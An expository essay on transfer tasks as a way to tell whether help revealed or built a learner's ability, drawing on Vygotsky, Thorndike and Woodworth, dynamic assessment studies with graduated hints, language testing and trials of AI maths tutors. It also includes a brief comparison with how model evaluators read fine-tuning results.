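# Transfer tasks as a test of whether help revealed an ability or built it

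## What the test is and what it is meant to tell apart

A transfer task tests what a learner carries over from earlier practice or help by posing a problem the learner has not practised. Psychologists have used such tasks to study teaching since the start of the twentieth century, and researchers now use them on language models. The tasks are useful because a learner can succeed with help for several reasons, and the success alone does not show which.

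Suppose an examiner asks a ten-year-old how many handshakes take place when five people all shake hands with one another once. She answers twenty. The examiner suggests trying it with three people first, but she is still stuck. The examiner then suggests numbering the people and writing down every pair. She writes ten pairs and gives the right answer. Next, the examiner gives her a new problem with no hints, asking how many matches take place when six football teams each play every other team once. She correctly answers fifteen.

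The two hints were help, meaning anything an examiner, teacher or engineer adds to make success more likely, such as a lesson, a set of instructions or further training. Her success on the football problem is transfer, meaning success on problems other than the ones she had help with. There are three explanations of what the hints did on the handshake problem.

Perhaps she could count pairs all along, from working out card swaps with her friends, and said twenty because she was in a hurry. In that case the hints revealed an ability she already had. Perhaps she had no way of counting pairs until the examiner suggested one, and now she has it. In that case the hints built the ability. Or perhaps the second hint left her so little to do that she was just following an instruction and counting lines on a page. In that case the examiner did part of the work, and her success may not last once the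 examiner stops helping.

Her fifteen matches count heavily against the idea that the examiner merely supplied the answer, since nobody helped her with the football teams. They are much weaker evidence about whether the earlier help revealed an ability or built it. A child who already knew how to count pairs would get fifteen, and so would one who had learned two minutes earlier. A hint can also do both, reminding a child of half a method and teaching her the other half.

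### Vygotsky's two children

The best-known argument for helping a child during an examination comes from *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), which the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky wrote before his death in 1934 and Stanley Mitchell later translated. Vygotsky asked readers to imagine two children whom ordinary tests place at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one of them solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as seven and a half. Testers of his day counted only what a child did alone, so they would have called these two equal. Vygotsky's term for the distance between what a child does alone and what the child does with help is usually translated as the zone of proximal development (Mitchell preferred "proximate").

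Vygotsky's account of why help works includes elements of both "revealed" and "built". He cited Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which animals could imitate only actions already within their reach, so successful imitation was a sign of an existing ability. He thought children could go further than this with an adult's guidance, though not without limit. He also held that teaching sets off developmental processes that would not arise without it, which means that it builds abilities. The standard English version of 1978, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, describes the abilities in the zone as "currently in an embryonic state". An embryonic ability is already partly there, so there is no sharp line between revealing it and building it.

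The two children are an illustration, and Vygotsky reported no scores for them. But he predicted that what a child can do with help today, she will do alone tomorrow. An examiner can check that prediction by taking the help away, and can check how far the new ability extends by changing the problem.

### Near transfer, far transfer and the trouble with grading them

How much a success on new problems shows depends on how different they are from the practised ones. In the encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) define near transfer as transfer between very similar contexts, as when a garage mechanic repairs the engine of a new car designed much like older models. Far transfer is between contexts that seem remote from one another, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment. Kaminske, in *Learner Perceived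 Similarity and Transfer*, places ordinary learning, near transfer and far transfer on one scale, from problems identical to the practised ones to problems quite unlike them.

No one has a precise way to separate near transfer from far transfer. Perkins and Salomon say that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions that "resist precise codification". Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves rings of different sizes between three pegs. Researchers rewrote it as a story about three extraterrestrial monsters who pass crystal globes to one another, under rules that are logically the same. Moving from the rings to the monsters could count as near transfer, because the puzzles are almost identical in structure, or as far transfer, because they have nothing in common on the surface. The football problem is ambiguous in the same way, because counting the games among six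 teams that all play each other is mathematically the same as counting the handshakes among six people.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed an early way to make the grading exact. At the time many educators believed in "formal discipline", the doctrine that hard subjects such as Latin train the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth's series of articles, *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), tested this by measuring one ability, training a different one, then measuring the first again, a design researchers still use. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess, and returned to the first set of shapes. All but one person improved more on shapes like those they had practised than on other shapes.

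Some of the results were surprisingly specific. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With about ten guesses at each size, a single gap like that could be luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that they could rule out chance in four of the six series of guesses they examined. In another experiment, people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Afterwards they were better at finding words with *e* and *r*, or with *s* and *p*, than words with *a* and *n*.

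Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share "identical elements". An element could be either a letter to look for or a thought. For example, someone judging the size of a triangle may think that it is about as big as a certain rectangle from the practice set, or may remember that she tends to guess low and add a little. On this view, the distance between two tasks depends on how many elements they share.

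Counting the elements requires a list of them, and for decades nobody had a good way to make one. Then the psychologists Singley and Anderson (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, broke tasks down into small procedural steps. They taught students several text editors one after another, and the number of steps that two editors shared predicted how much time the students saved in learning the later one. *Learning and Transfer* (National Research Council, 2000), a chapter of a survey of research on learning, reports this result and adds that the savings were large even between editors that looked very different, as long as their underlying structure was the same.

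The theory works well where a researcher can write the steps down. It works less well where the shared element is an idea, because then the distance depends on the learner as well as the tasks. The same National Research Council chapter describes an experiment by Charles Judd in which two groups of children threw darts at an underwater target. One group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target seem to be where it is not. The groups did equally well with the target 12 inches down, but when the experimenters moved it to 4 inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better. They could use the same principle at both depths, while the other children had only the feel of a throw that no longer worked.

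Roughly a century after the first of these experiments, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attributed the disagreement to comparisons of "apples and oranges" and replaced the single scale from near to far transfer with nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner carries over: the type of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of change in performance measured, and how much the learner has to remember unaided. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity, the social situation, and the modality (such as written or spoken).

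The football problem, given five minutes later at the same table, differs from the practised problem on these dimensions in little but its story. The handshake problem itself, if it came up a month later while the girl was planning a party, would have the same content but be distant in time, place and purpose. Either could be published as far transfer, and a child could easily manage one and fail the other. The National Research Council gives a real case of this kind, in which some Brazilian street children could do mathematics while selling things in the street but could not answer similar problems in a school setting. Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single average figure for the strength of far transfer would be misguided. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests under the conditions that matter for many key questions.

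### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens next. The table sets them out for a learner who has just succeeded with help.

| What the help did | Same kind of problem, help withdrawn | Near transfer, no help | Far transfer, no help | Amount of help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed an ability | Success, unless the learner needs the reminder every time | Success | Success as wide as the old ability, which may be wide or narrow | Little; a vague hint may be enough |
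| Built an ability | Success, if the lesson took hold | Success, weaker as the problems grow less alike | Less likely; depends on whether the learner picked up a general principle | More; the help has to contain what the learner lacked |
| Supplied part of the work | Failure | Failure | Failure | The same again on every new problem |

These are tendencies, and learners depart from them in both directions. The National Research Council describes a case that fits the claim that a newly built ability transfers poorly. A college student practised remembering strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to more than seventy by turning them into running times he already knew from athletics. When the experimenters switched to letters, he was back to about seven. This is only one student, though, and his method happened to depend on numbers.

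A lesson can also build an ability that transfers to new problems. In Max Wertheimer's work on the area of a parallelogram, which the same chapter summarises, some pupils learned to drop a perpendicular and apply a formula. Others learned to see that moving a triangle from one end to the other turns the figure into a rectangle. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms, but only the second could handle unfamiliar figures. The first group responded, "We haven't had that yet." Both lessons built an ability, so an examiner can't conclude from failure at far transfer that pupils learned nothing, or from success that they already had the ability.

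Researchers have gone wrong by leaving out the column on withdrawing the help. In the 1980s many studies tested whether children who learned to program in the language LOGO became better at solving problems in general, and they often found no difference. According to the National Research Council, many of these studies had never measured how much LOGO the children had learned. When researchers did check, they often found that the children had learned too little for it to transfer, and later studies that paid attention to this did find transfer to related tasks. An examiner can conclude little from a failure on new problems without knowing that the learner can do the old ones alone.

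Even then, the failure has several possible causes. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, lists some: the students may never have learned the material, may have forgotten it, may know it but not notice that it applies, or may notice and still be unable to use it. A student who knows the material but doesn't notice that it applies has an ability that a reminder would reveal. If she needs the reminder each time, she will fail without it, just like a student whose teacher had been doing the work. The way to tell these two apart is to change the help rather than remove it. A reminder that contains none of the solution ("does this look like anything you did earlier?") should be enough for the first student and no help to the second.

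This is why the amount of help has its own column. Thorndike and Woodworth saw that training might not improve a second ability but still help a person improve at it faster, and their before-and-after tests could not detect this. Examiners have since tried to detect it by giving hints in a fixed order, from vague to explicit, and counting how many the learner needs. This is a form of dynamic assessment, in which the examiner helps the learner during the test and records the response.

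### Teachers and model evaluators read the same result differently

The same questions come up for language models, which are programs that answer questions by predicting how a text continues. What a model can do depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its makers adjust by training it on an enormous body of text. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model before it answers. It may include instructions or worked examples and may change the answer a great deal, but it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training, does change them. A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of the prompt and the training data and use only for testing, so it serves the same purpose as the football problem. Researchers have to watch for contamination, which is the presence of test problems in the model's training data.

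Removing a prompt cannot show whether it revealed a skill or supplied an answer, because in either case the model goes back to exactly what it was before. Fine-tuning is more like a lesson, since its effect stays in the weights.

Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on fifty solved algebra problems, and it gets better at geometry, probability and physics as well. Evaluators, the people who measure what models can do, would often take this as a sign that the model already had those skills. They would argue that fifty algebra problems contain no geometry, so the geometry must have come from the main training, and the fine-tuning only got the model to use it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make this argument exact by measuring what training adds. It describes the issue as whether fine-tuning brings out latent capabilities or adds new ones, and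 treats the answer as essential for capability evaluation and safety.

A schoolteacher whose pupil worked through fifty algebra problems and then improved at geometry and physics would conclude nearly the opposite, that the pupil had really learned something. For a teacher, wide success on new problems distinguishes real learning from rote. The National Research Council's reasoning is that kinds of teaching that look equally good on a test of memory can look quite different on a test of transfer.

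Both readings can be sensible, because the teacher and the evaluator have different questions. The teacher worries that the pupil has memorised answers or leaned on help, and wide transfer is strong evidence against that. The evaluator wants to know whether the skill is new or old, and wide transfer is much weaker evidence on that question.

Suppose that far transfer is 80% likely when the help revealed an ability and 40% likely when the help built one, and that the two explanations are equally likely before the test. Out of 100 learners, 50 had the ability all along, and 40 of those succeed on the far problem. The other 50 acquired it from the help, and 20 of those succeed. Since 40 of the 60 who succeed already had the ability, success raises the probability that the help revealed it from 50% to 67%. An examiner who drew that conclusion from success would still be wrong one time in three.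 With these numbers, failure is somewhat more informative, because only 10 of the 40 learners who fail had the ability all along, which lowers the probability to 25%.

The teacher wants to know whether help built the ability or merely supplied the answer. Suppose the chance of far transfer is 5% for a learner who was only given the answer and still 40% for one who has built the ability. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a success raises the probability of "built" from 50% to 89%. The same success is much weaker evidence on the evaluator's question.

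The conclusion also depends on starting assumptions. An evaluator who knows that a model has trained on many geometry textbooks may begin at 90% for "revealed", and a success raises that to about 95%. A teacher whose pupil has never had a geometry lesson may begin at 10%, and a success raises that to about 18%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they finish almost as far apart as they started. The teacher's 10% may be too low, though. Vygotsky insisted that school "never starts in an empty space", since children have been dividing and comparing things for years before anyone teaches them arithmetic. A pupil's history is harder to inspect than a model's training data, and it is easy to credit a lesson with an ability the pupil already had.

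The evaluators' argument also relies on how little training the model needed. To include this in the estimate, suppose two hints are enough 60% of the time when the ability was already there and 20% of the time when the help had to build it. Multiplying this three-to-one ratio by the odds from the far transfer would give six-to-one odds, or 86%, that the help revealed the ability. The multiplication is valid only if the two observations are independent under each explanation, and they probably aren't. A child who can build a method from two hints learns quickly, and quick learners are also most likely to apply a new method to very different problems.

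## Counting hints on new problems: the Illinois studies and later computerised tests

In the 1980s the psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione and their students at the University of Illinois began scoring children by how many hints they needed to solve a problem, with the hints going from vague to explicit. Campione and Brown presented the approach and some first results in *Dynamic assessment* (1985).

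The Illinois researchers counted the hints twice, once while the child learned to solve one kind of problem and again on problems the child had not practised. The second count makes the procedure a transfer test.

### The procedure, with letter series

The child first takes a pretest alone, which shows what she cannot yet do without help. In the learning phase she works through problems of one kind, getting a hint only when she is stuck, until she can solve them without hints. The examiner counts the hints she needs, then sets new problems that differ more and more from the practised ones, gives hints in the same way, and counts them again.

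Mehri Kamrood, Davoudi and colleagues summarise the Illinois group's definitions of transfer distance in *Transcendence of Learning in an Online Computerized Dynamic Test of English Listening*. Near-transfer problems combined the practised rules in new ways. Far-transfer problems required a new but related rule as well as the practised ones, and very far transfer problems were more complex still. The examples below are invented to fit these definitions. In each, the child has to supply the next two letters of a series.

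| Stage | Problem | Answer | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | A M B N C O ? ? | D P | Two interleaved series, each moving forward one letter |
| Practised | G S G S G S ? ? | G S | Two interleaved series, each staying the same |
| Repeated | E R F S G T ? ? | H U | Only the letters |
| Near transfer | T C T D T E ? ? | T F | One series stays the same while the other moves forward |
| Far transfer | A Z B Y C X ? ? | D W | One series moves backward |
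| Very far transfer | A spy writes MILK as NHMJ. How does she write BOAT? | CNBS | The forward and backward rules, in a code |

For the first problem, the examiner might begin by asking whether it looks like anything the child has done before. If that fails, the examiner asks her to read the letters aloud and listen for ones that go together. The third hint is that every other letter runs A, B, C. For the fourth, the examiner continues that series to D and asks her to do the same with M, N, O. The fifth hint is the answer. The child's score is the number of hints she needs, so a lower score is better.

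The order of the hints matters as much as their number. A child who succeeds after the first hint probably already had a method, while by the fourth hint the examiner has solved half the problem for her.

The lesson didn't include the backward rule used in the far-transfer problem. A child who solves that problem without a hint may have applied something more general from the lesson, such as splitting the letters into two series and watching how each one changes. Or she may already have been good at running through the alphabet backwards.

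### What the Illinois group took transfer to measure

In a 1985 study, Campione, Brown, Ferrara, Jones and Steinberg compared groups of children who differed in measured intelligence. The groups learned the original problems equally well but differed on the transfer problems. An examiner who stopped after the lesson would have rated them equal, like Vygotsky's two children. Ferrara, Brown and Campione then published a 1986 study of inductive reasoning, which means finding a rule from examples and is the skill needed to solve letter series.

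In her doctoral dissertation, *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development* (1987), Roberta Ferrara then moved the method from puzzles to school arithmetic. She first measured kindergarteners' IQ, their knowledge of counting, and their ability to solve single-digit addition problems told as stories with toys. Each child then learned to solve some of the addition problems by counting out tokens, with hints when needed. Next, the children worked on transfer problems that differed from the learned ones in systematic ways, again with hints. At the end, they repeated the first tests alone.

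Ferrara examined what predicted each child's improvement, after allowing for the child's starting level. IQ and knowledge of counting together accounted for up to 37% of the differences in improvement between children, and the number of hints a child had needed on the transfer problems accounted for a further 32%. She concluded that how well children respond to teaching depends greatly on their ability to apply prior knowledge flexibly, as well as on their general ability and existing knowledge.

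The Illinois group took transfer to measure how flexibly a learner uses the skills she has. This does not show whether the lesson revealed her ability or built it, because a flexible child would need few hints on new problems in either case.

Their results could also have arisen if the groups in the 1985 study differed in what they had learned but were equally flexible in using it. Two groups that need the same number of hints in a lesson may still have learned different things from it, and the difference may show only on an unfamiliar problem, as it did with Wertheimer's parallelograms.

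Alternatively, the children who did better on transfer may have started with more relevant knowledge. Ferrara tested counting and addition beforehand to guard against this, but such tests are never complete. A child who had played shop at home might know things about adding that a counting test does not cover. She would then need fewer hints on the transfer problems and also gain more by the end.

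The hints in the transfer phase are a problem too, because children can learn from them. Two children might each receive five hints over five far-transfer problems. One needs all five on the first problem and none afterwards, so she learned the backward rule during the test. The other needs one vague hint on every problem, so she has the method but has to be reminded of it each time. Their totals are the same, although the hints taught the first child a rule and only reminded the second of a method she had. Recording the number of hints on each problem, or whether each child's first attempt at it succeeded, would distinguish the two children.

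This objection is weaker against Ferrara's main result. The transfer hints were extra addition lessons that the children received before the final test. But the children who received the most extra lessons gained the least, so the lessons can't explain why children who needed fewer hints gained more.

A larger gap in Ferrara's study is that every child had the lesson, so nobody can say how many hints the children would have needed on the transfer problems without it. Suppose trained children need three hints on average, and similar children who go straight from the pretest to the transfer problems need eight. Then the lesson saved five hints. If both groups need three, the lesson had no visible effect on new problems, and the children either already had the ability or picked it up from the transfer hints. Even a saving of five hints would not prove that the ability was new, since a lesson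 can also save hints by reminding children of something they already know.

### Resing's tests and an untrained comparison group

The Dutch psychologist Wilma Resing extended the Illinois method by recording the kind of hint that helped each child as well as the number of hints. Her tests distinguish hints about how to approach a problem, hints about the rule, and step-by-step guidance to the solution. *Puzzling with potential* (Stevenson, 2012), a doctoral thesis that Resing supervised at Leiden, describes one such test, AnimaLogica. Each puzzle has four boxes, three of which contain animals. If a red dog becomes a blue dog in the top row, and the bottom row starts with a red cat, the child has to put a blue cat in the empty box. The animals can also change in size, position, number and the direction they face.

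The examiner has five hints. In the first, the examiner asks how the child solved this kind of puzzle before and explains the task in more detail. The second is a card listing four steps: look closely, think about how the animals change, apply this to the empty box, and check. In the third, the examiner works through the card with the child, using words and gestures. The fourth is a summary of the changes across and down. In the fifth, the examiner asks about one feature at a time ("Which direction should the dog face?") and corrects each answer until the puzzle is complete.

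Stevenson tried this on 64 Dutch children aged seven and eight and included the kind of comparison group that Ferrara's design lacked. Half the children worked on eight puzzles with the hints, and the other half practised the puzzles without hints or feedback. Everyone took a test of similar puzzles before and after. There were also three transfer tasks:

- analogies of the same form made of geometric shapes instead of animals;
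- number and shape series to complete, which need a different kind of inductive reasoning;
- a reversal task, in which the child made up an animal puzzle and explained to the examiner how to solve it.

The children who had hints improved more on the animal puzzles, but the effect was small, explaining about 6% of the variation in improvement, and only just statistically significant. On the transfer tasks, Stevenson found no reliable difference between the groups. In the reversal task, where a correct puzzle earned a point for each kind of change in it, the children who had hints averaged 2.47 and the others 1.69, but scores varied widely within each group. The clearest predictor of a child's score on that task was how many puzzles she had solved before anyone helped her.

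That last result suggests that success at reversal depended mostly on abilities the children already had. But with only 32 children in each group, a comparison on one task would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about half the time. The children who went on to receive hints also had lower starting scores on geometric analogies, one of the transfer tasks.

The children had taken the shape analogies and the series as pretests, and Stevenson suggests that practising a wrong method there may have made it harder to use a right one later. She therefore advises against pretesting transfer tasks. She also notes that the training was short, and points to studies with longer training that did find transfer. In one, by Harpaz-Itay and colleagues, twelve-year-olds who learned to solve verbal analogies also improved on analogies with shapes and numbers. They improved more if they had learned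 to construct analogies than if they had only chosen answers from a list.

Other studies she reviews show why the practice group matters. Roth-Van der Werf, Resing and Slenders trained children on inductive reasoning. On tasks that looked like the training, these children improved more than children who had only practised. They also improved on tasks that looked different, but practice alone could account for that improvement. Without the practice group, the researchers could have reported it as far transfer.

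In a larger study by Stevenson of 252 children aged five to nine, those trained with graduated hints improved more on the practised kind of puzzle than those told only whether their answers were right, which is evidence that the hints do something beyond practice. She describes the hints as a way to raise a child's performance temporarily, so that the examiner can see how the child responds to instruction. If the hints are a probe and not a course of teaching, the lack of transfer is unsurprising and doesn't count against using the test to find out what kind of instruction suits a child. It is still evidence against calling the children's improvement a new general ability.

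### Transfer scores in language testing

Researchers in language teaching took up the method for a different reason. Poehner (2007), in *Beyond the Test*, argued that testing and teaching should be a single activity, in which the examiner finds out how a learner's abilities are developing by helping them develop. Following Vygotsky, he held that real development has to go beyond doing better on one task. So after helping a learner with a task, the examiner should go on to harder ones. Poehner called this step transcendence.

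His examples came from advanced students of French who told stories aloud with an examiner's support. As Mehri Kamrood and colleagues describe the study, he then set two further tasks. One was to retell a more difficult video clip that needed specialised vocabulary, and the other replaced the video with a literary text. Two students had performed equally well in the original assessment, but only one coped with the harder tasks. The other's earlier difficulties returned.

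Poehner wants the assessment to teach, so for him the examiner's help in the harder tasks is not a flaw. But because of that help, the results can't show what the students could do before. The two students illustrate well how equal performance with help can hide a difference, though two people are too few to show how common such differences are.

One-to-one assessment takes a lot of time, so later researchers moved the hints onto computers. Usually, a learner who chooses a wrong answer gets a vague hint and another try, with more explicit hints after further mistakes. Qin and van Compernolle (2021), in *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese*, set out principles for such tests, including putting harder items at the end to help distinguish mastery of one task from a broader change in the learner. They tested how well 67 students at American universities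 understood what a Chinese speaker means but does not say. The test began with indirect acceptances and refusals ("I have a lot of work to catch up on") and then moved to indirect opinions, which are harder to interpret because they follow fewer conventions. For example, "You should run a restaurant!" may be praise for someone's cooking or a joke about it.

Some of these tests report several scores for each person. Izadi, Izadi and Heidari (2023), in *The potential of an adaptive computerized dynamic assessment tutor*, tested the English listening of 75 Iranian learners. The program had an easy test and a difficult one, each with 20 questions, and moved a learner to the difficult test if she needed no more than 12 hints on the first five easy questions. Learners had up to four hints on comprehension questions, such as multiple choice, and up to six on questions where they had to produce the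 answer themselves. The program then reported five scores:

- an unaided score, which gives credit only for correct first answers;
- a hinted score, which starts from full marks and loses a point for every hint;
- a gain score, which is the hinted score minus the unaided one;
- a learning potential score, which is the hinted score plus the gain, divided by the maximum possible score;
- a transfer score, which comes from four harder questions in each test, with the same kinds of hints available.

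On the easy test the average rose from 15.4 unaided to 46.8 with hints, and on the difficult test from 18.0 to 41.3. Izadi and colleagues conclude that the program improved the learners' listening, but the scoring rule makes this conclusion unsafe. Both scales give the same points for a correct first answer, and only the hinted scale gives points for a correct answer after a hint, so no learner can score lower with hints than without. The average would rise even if the hints taught nothing and learners only corrected a few slips on the second attempt.

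The transfer score should be a better guide, but no group took the transfer questions without the earlier hints. Learners with high learning potential scores did better on the transfer questions than those with low ones, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.79 on the easy test and 0.31 on the difficult test (1 would mean they rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated). Izadi and colleagues take this as a sign that learners had absorbed the help. However, learners who were already good at listening would do well on both the ordinary questions and the harder ones, so the two scores would be correlated even if nobody had absorbed anything. The groups with low learning potential also had only three people on the easy test and four on the difficult one.

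Individual results show how loosely the scores fit together. These four learners took the easy test.

| Learner | Unaided | With hints | Learning potential | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reza | 20 | 42 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Nima | 20 | 52 | 1.06 | 14 |
| Sarah | 8 | 35 | 0.78 | 16 |
| Ali | 8 | 57 | 1.34 | 14 |

Reza and Nima fit the theory well. They did equally well alone, but Nima made better use of the hints and then did better on the transfer questions. Sarah and Ali also did equally well alone, and Ali made far better use of the hints, but Sarah did slightly better on transfer. With only four transfer questions, one lucky or unlucky answer could reverse either comparison.

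Mehri Kamrood and colleagues ran a similar listening test with 43 English students at two Iranian universities. It had 19 ordinary questions followed by six harder transfer questions, all multiple choice with five options. A correct first answer earned four points, and each hint took off one. With hints, the students averaged 74.9% on the ordinary questions and 74.5% on the transfer questions. The researchers concluded that the students had done about as well on the harder questions, so they had probably carried their learning over to them.

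Students did better on the transfer question about inference than on the earlier inference questions (74% against 66%) and worse on the one about vocabulary (59% against 69%). The researchers suggest that the hints gave students a workable strategy for inference, whereas vocabulary takes longer to build. That's plausible, but each type had only one transfer question, so either change could come from the particular question.

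Guessing can inflate the scores. A student who understands nothing, ignores the hints and picks a different option each time is equally likely to find the answer on her first, second, third or fourth try, or not at all. She therefore earns 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points with equal probability, for an average of 2 out of 4, or 50%. Her unaided score would be about 20%, which gives her a learning potential score of 0.8, in the middle band of the scale that Izadi and colleagues use.

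Real students listen and use the hints, so they are not pure guessers, but a hinted score of 75% is still only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Mehri Kamrood and colleagues describe two students who both scored 44 out of 76 with hints, then scored 13 and 18 out of 24 on the transfer questions. They present this as a case of equal performance followed by unequal transfer. But nearly one pure guesser in five would score 44 or more, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the two students had equal ability. The researchers had already excluded 11 other volunteers who finished too quickly to have listened to all the recordings, so guessing was a concern in this study.

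Two changes would make the transfer score more informative. The program could separately report correct first answers on the transfer questions, which it already records, to show what a learner can do alone on harder material. Some learners could also take the same questions without any earlier hints, as in some trials of AI tutors that compare students after the help is removed. This would show whether the hints contributed to the other learners' performance.

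### Does any of it reach the classroom?

Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) reviewed the field in *Dynamic assessment* and found that it had not lived up to its promise for education. Their criticism is credible partly because Resing had spent decades developing these tests. Elliott and his colleagues distinguish dynamic testing, which uses help to learn more about how people reason, from dynamic assessment, which is supposed to lead to better teaching for a particular child. They say that dynamic testing, including Resing's own work, has taught researchers a great deal but has not yet given significant guidance on how to teach individual children.

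The review's main evidence concerns programmes that train general mental processes, such as attention control or working memory (holding information in mind briefly while using it). The hope was that a dynamic assessment would find a child's weak process, training would strengthen it, and schoolwork would improve. Training can improve performance on laboratory tasks, but the review finds that these gains do not appear to transfer to settings such as classrooms. They may reflect practice or a strategy that works only on the training task. The review cites a survey by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies in which struggling pupils received teaching aimed at mental processes. Few of the studies showed that this teaching worked, and even fewer showed that it worked without ordinary academic teaching.

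Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict this, since a working-memory game may share very few elements with reading.

The review quotes or cites several other researchers who defend these approaches. Adele Diamond and Sam Wass argue that training programmes are an effective way to improve abilities such as self-control and attention. Cecil Reynolds and Sally Shaywitz argue that children fail at reading for different reasons, and that a school which doesn't assess their mental abilities will end up treating them all alike. Jack Fletcher, a critic of such assessments, answers that there is little evidence for matching teaching to a child's mental profile. He says the best evidence for matching comes from teaching based on strengths and weaknesses in the academic skills themselves.

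The two sides disagree mainly about what to assess and train. Fletcher's point is compatible with dynamic assessment of schoolwork itself, and the review describes a shift toward it, with newer tests using reading and mathematics instead of puzzles like those in IQ tests. Ferrara's addition problems were an early example. A hint about adding is much closer to classroom work than a hint about animal puzzles, and so is Poehner's help with telling a story in French.

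Ferrara's results support using hint counts to predict how a child will learn, and the criticism does not refute that use. Elliott and colleagues think prediction is the less useful goal, because a teacher can't tell from a forecast what to do. Their example is Olivia, a struggling pupil whose dynamic assessment shows a lot of untapped potential. Unless her schooling changes, that potential is unlikely to appear, and the forecast will look wrong.

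In 2003, Elliott had called for studies to test whether teachers get better results from their pupils when they receive recommendations from a dynamic assessment. Fifteen years later, the review reported that nobody had published one.

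## AI tutors in mathematics and programming: scores after the help is taken away

Hint counts record how a learner does while help is still available. In most trials of AI tutors, people practise with a chatbot, a program that uses a language model to reply to typed questions, and then take a test without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys trials of this kind from 2023 to 2026, in subjects from coding to medicine. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to use the AI by chance, so the groups should start out alike apart from luck.

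### A school trial with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions over one semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the pupils had already covered, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops.

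The groups differed only in the practice period. One group had its course books and notes. A second also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and instructed to help the pupil solve the problem. The third had a tutor built on the same model, but with a much longer prompt. For every problem, teachers had written out the solution, the mistakes pupils tend to make and how to respond to them. The model's instructions were to ask for the pupil's own work first, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. This approach is a looser version of graduated hints.

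Scores in the table are percentages of the maximum. The score in each chatbot row is the average of the group with books plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor with teachers' hints | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had only had books, and the tutor group did about the same as the book group. The margin of error rules out an exam benefit from the tutor of more than about two points.

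The exam tested near transfer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the problems, which teachers wrote in pairs. In one practice problem, pupils counted the groups of five with at least one boy that could be chosen from six girls and five boys. In the paired exam problem, they counted the four-person medical crews with at least one nurse that could be chosen from four doctors and five nurses. Both can be solved by counting every possible group and subtracting those that break the condition.

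Some pairs of practice and exam problems differ in more than their story. In one practice problem, pupils count the ways to split twelve people into three unnamed teams of four. They have to divide by six at the end, because the same three teams can be listed in six orders. The exam problem splits fifteen people into three teams of five, called A, B and C. Because these teams have names, a pupil who had memorised the practice solution would wrongly divide by six and get an answer six times too small.

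The exam came straight after practice, so it says nothing about what pupils remembered a month later.

### What the exam shows about the help

The chatbot's users did not beat the book group on the exam, which suggests that the chatbot built no more ability to solve these problems than books and notes would have. The extra 37 points that the tutor group scored in practice disappeared when the tutor was taken away, as one would expect if the tutor had supplied them. This applies only to the extra points, because the tutor group still solved about a third of the exam with their own ability, as the book group did.

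The tutor never gave the full solution, but it could still supply much of the success in practice. Its prompt told it to say whether a pupil's answer was right, so pupils could try again after a wrong one. A hint could also include the next step, so pupils could get past steps where they were stuck. Like the hinted scores in the computerised listening tests, the practice score goes up whether or not the hints teach anything.

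Comparison with the book group shows that the tutor did no detectable harm and the plain chatbot did some. A fall in scores after help ends is hard to interpret without such a comparison. Here the fall was larger in the tutor group (65 to 32) than in the plain chatbot group (42 to 27), which by itself could suggest that the tutor did more harm.

"Harm" here means that pupils ended up worse than they would have been with books, not necessarily that they lost anything. The book group scored five points higher than the chatbot group on the exam, but there was no test at the start of each session, so it is unclear whether the chatbot group learned less or got worse. If the average pupil would have scored 25 before practising, the book group gained seven points and the chatbot group gained two. If the average pupil would have scored 30, the book group gained two points and the chatbot group lost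 three.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. GPT-4 might have misled pupils, since it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer. Or pupils might have used it as a crutch, copying answers instead of practising. The researchers favour the second explanation. In most sessions, about two-thirds of the first messages to the plain chatbot either pasted in the question or asked for the answer. Pupils also did worse on practice problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong by using a wrong method, but they did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems.

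The messages are good evidence of copying. The second finding is weaker because its margin of error is wide enough that GPT-4's wrong methods could account for most of the five-point loss.

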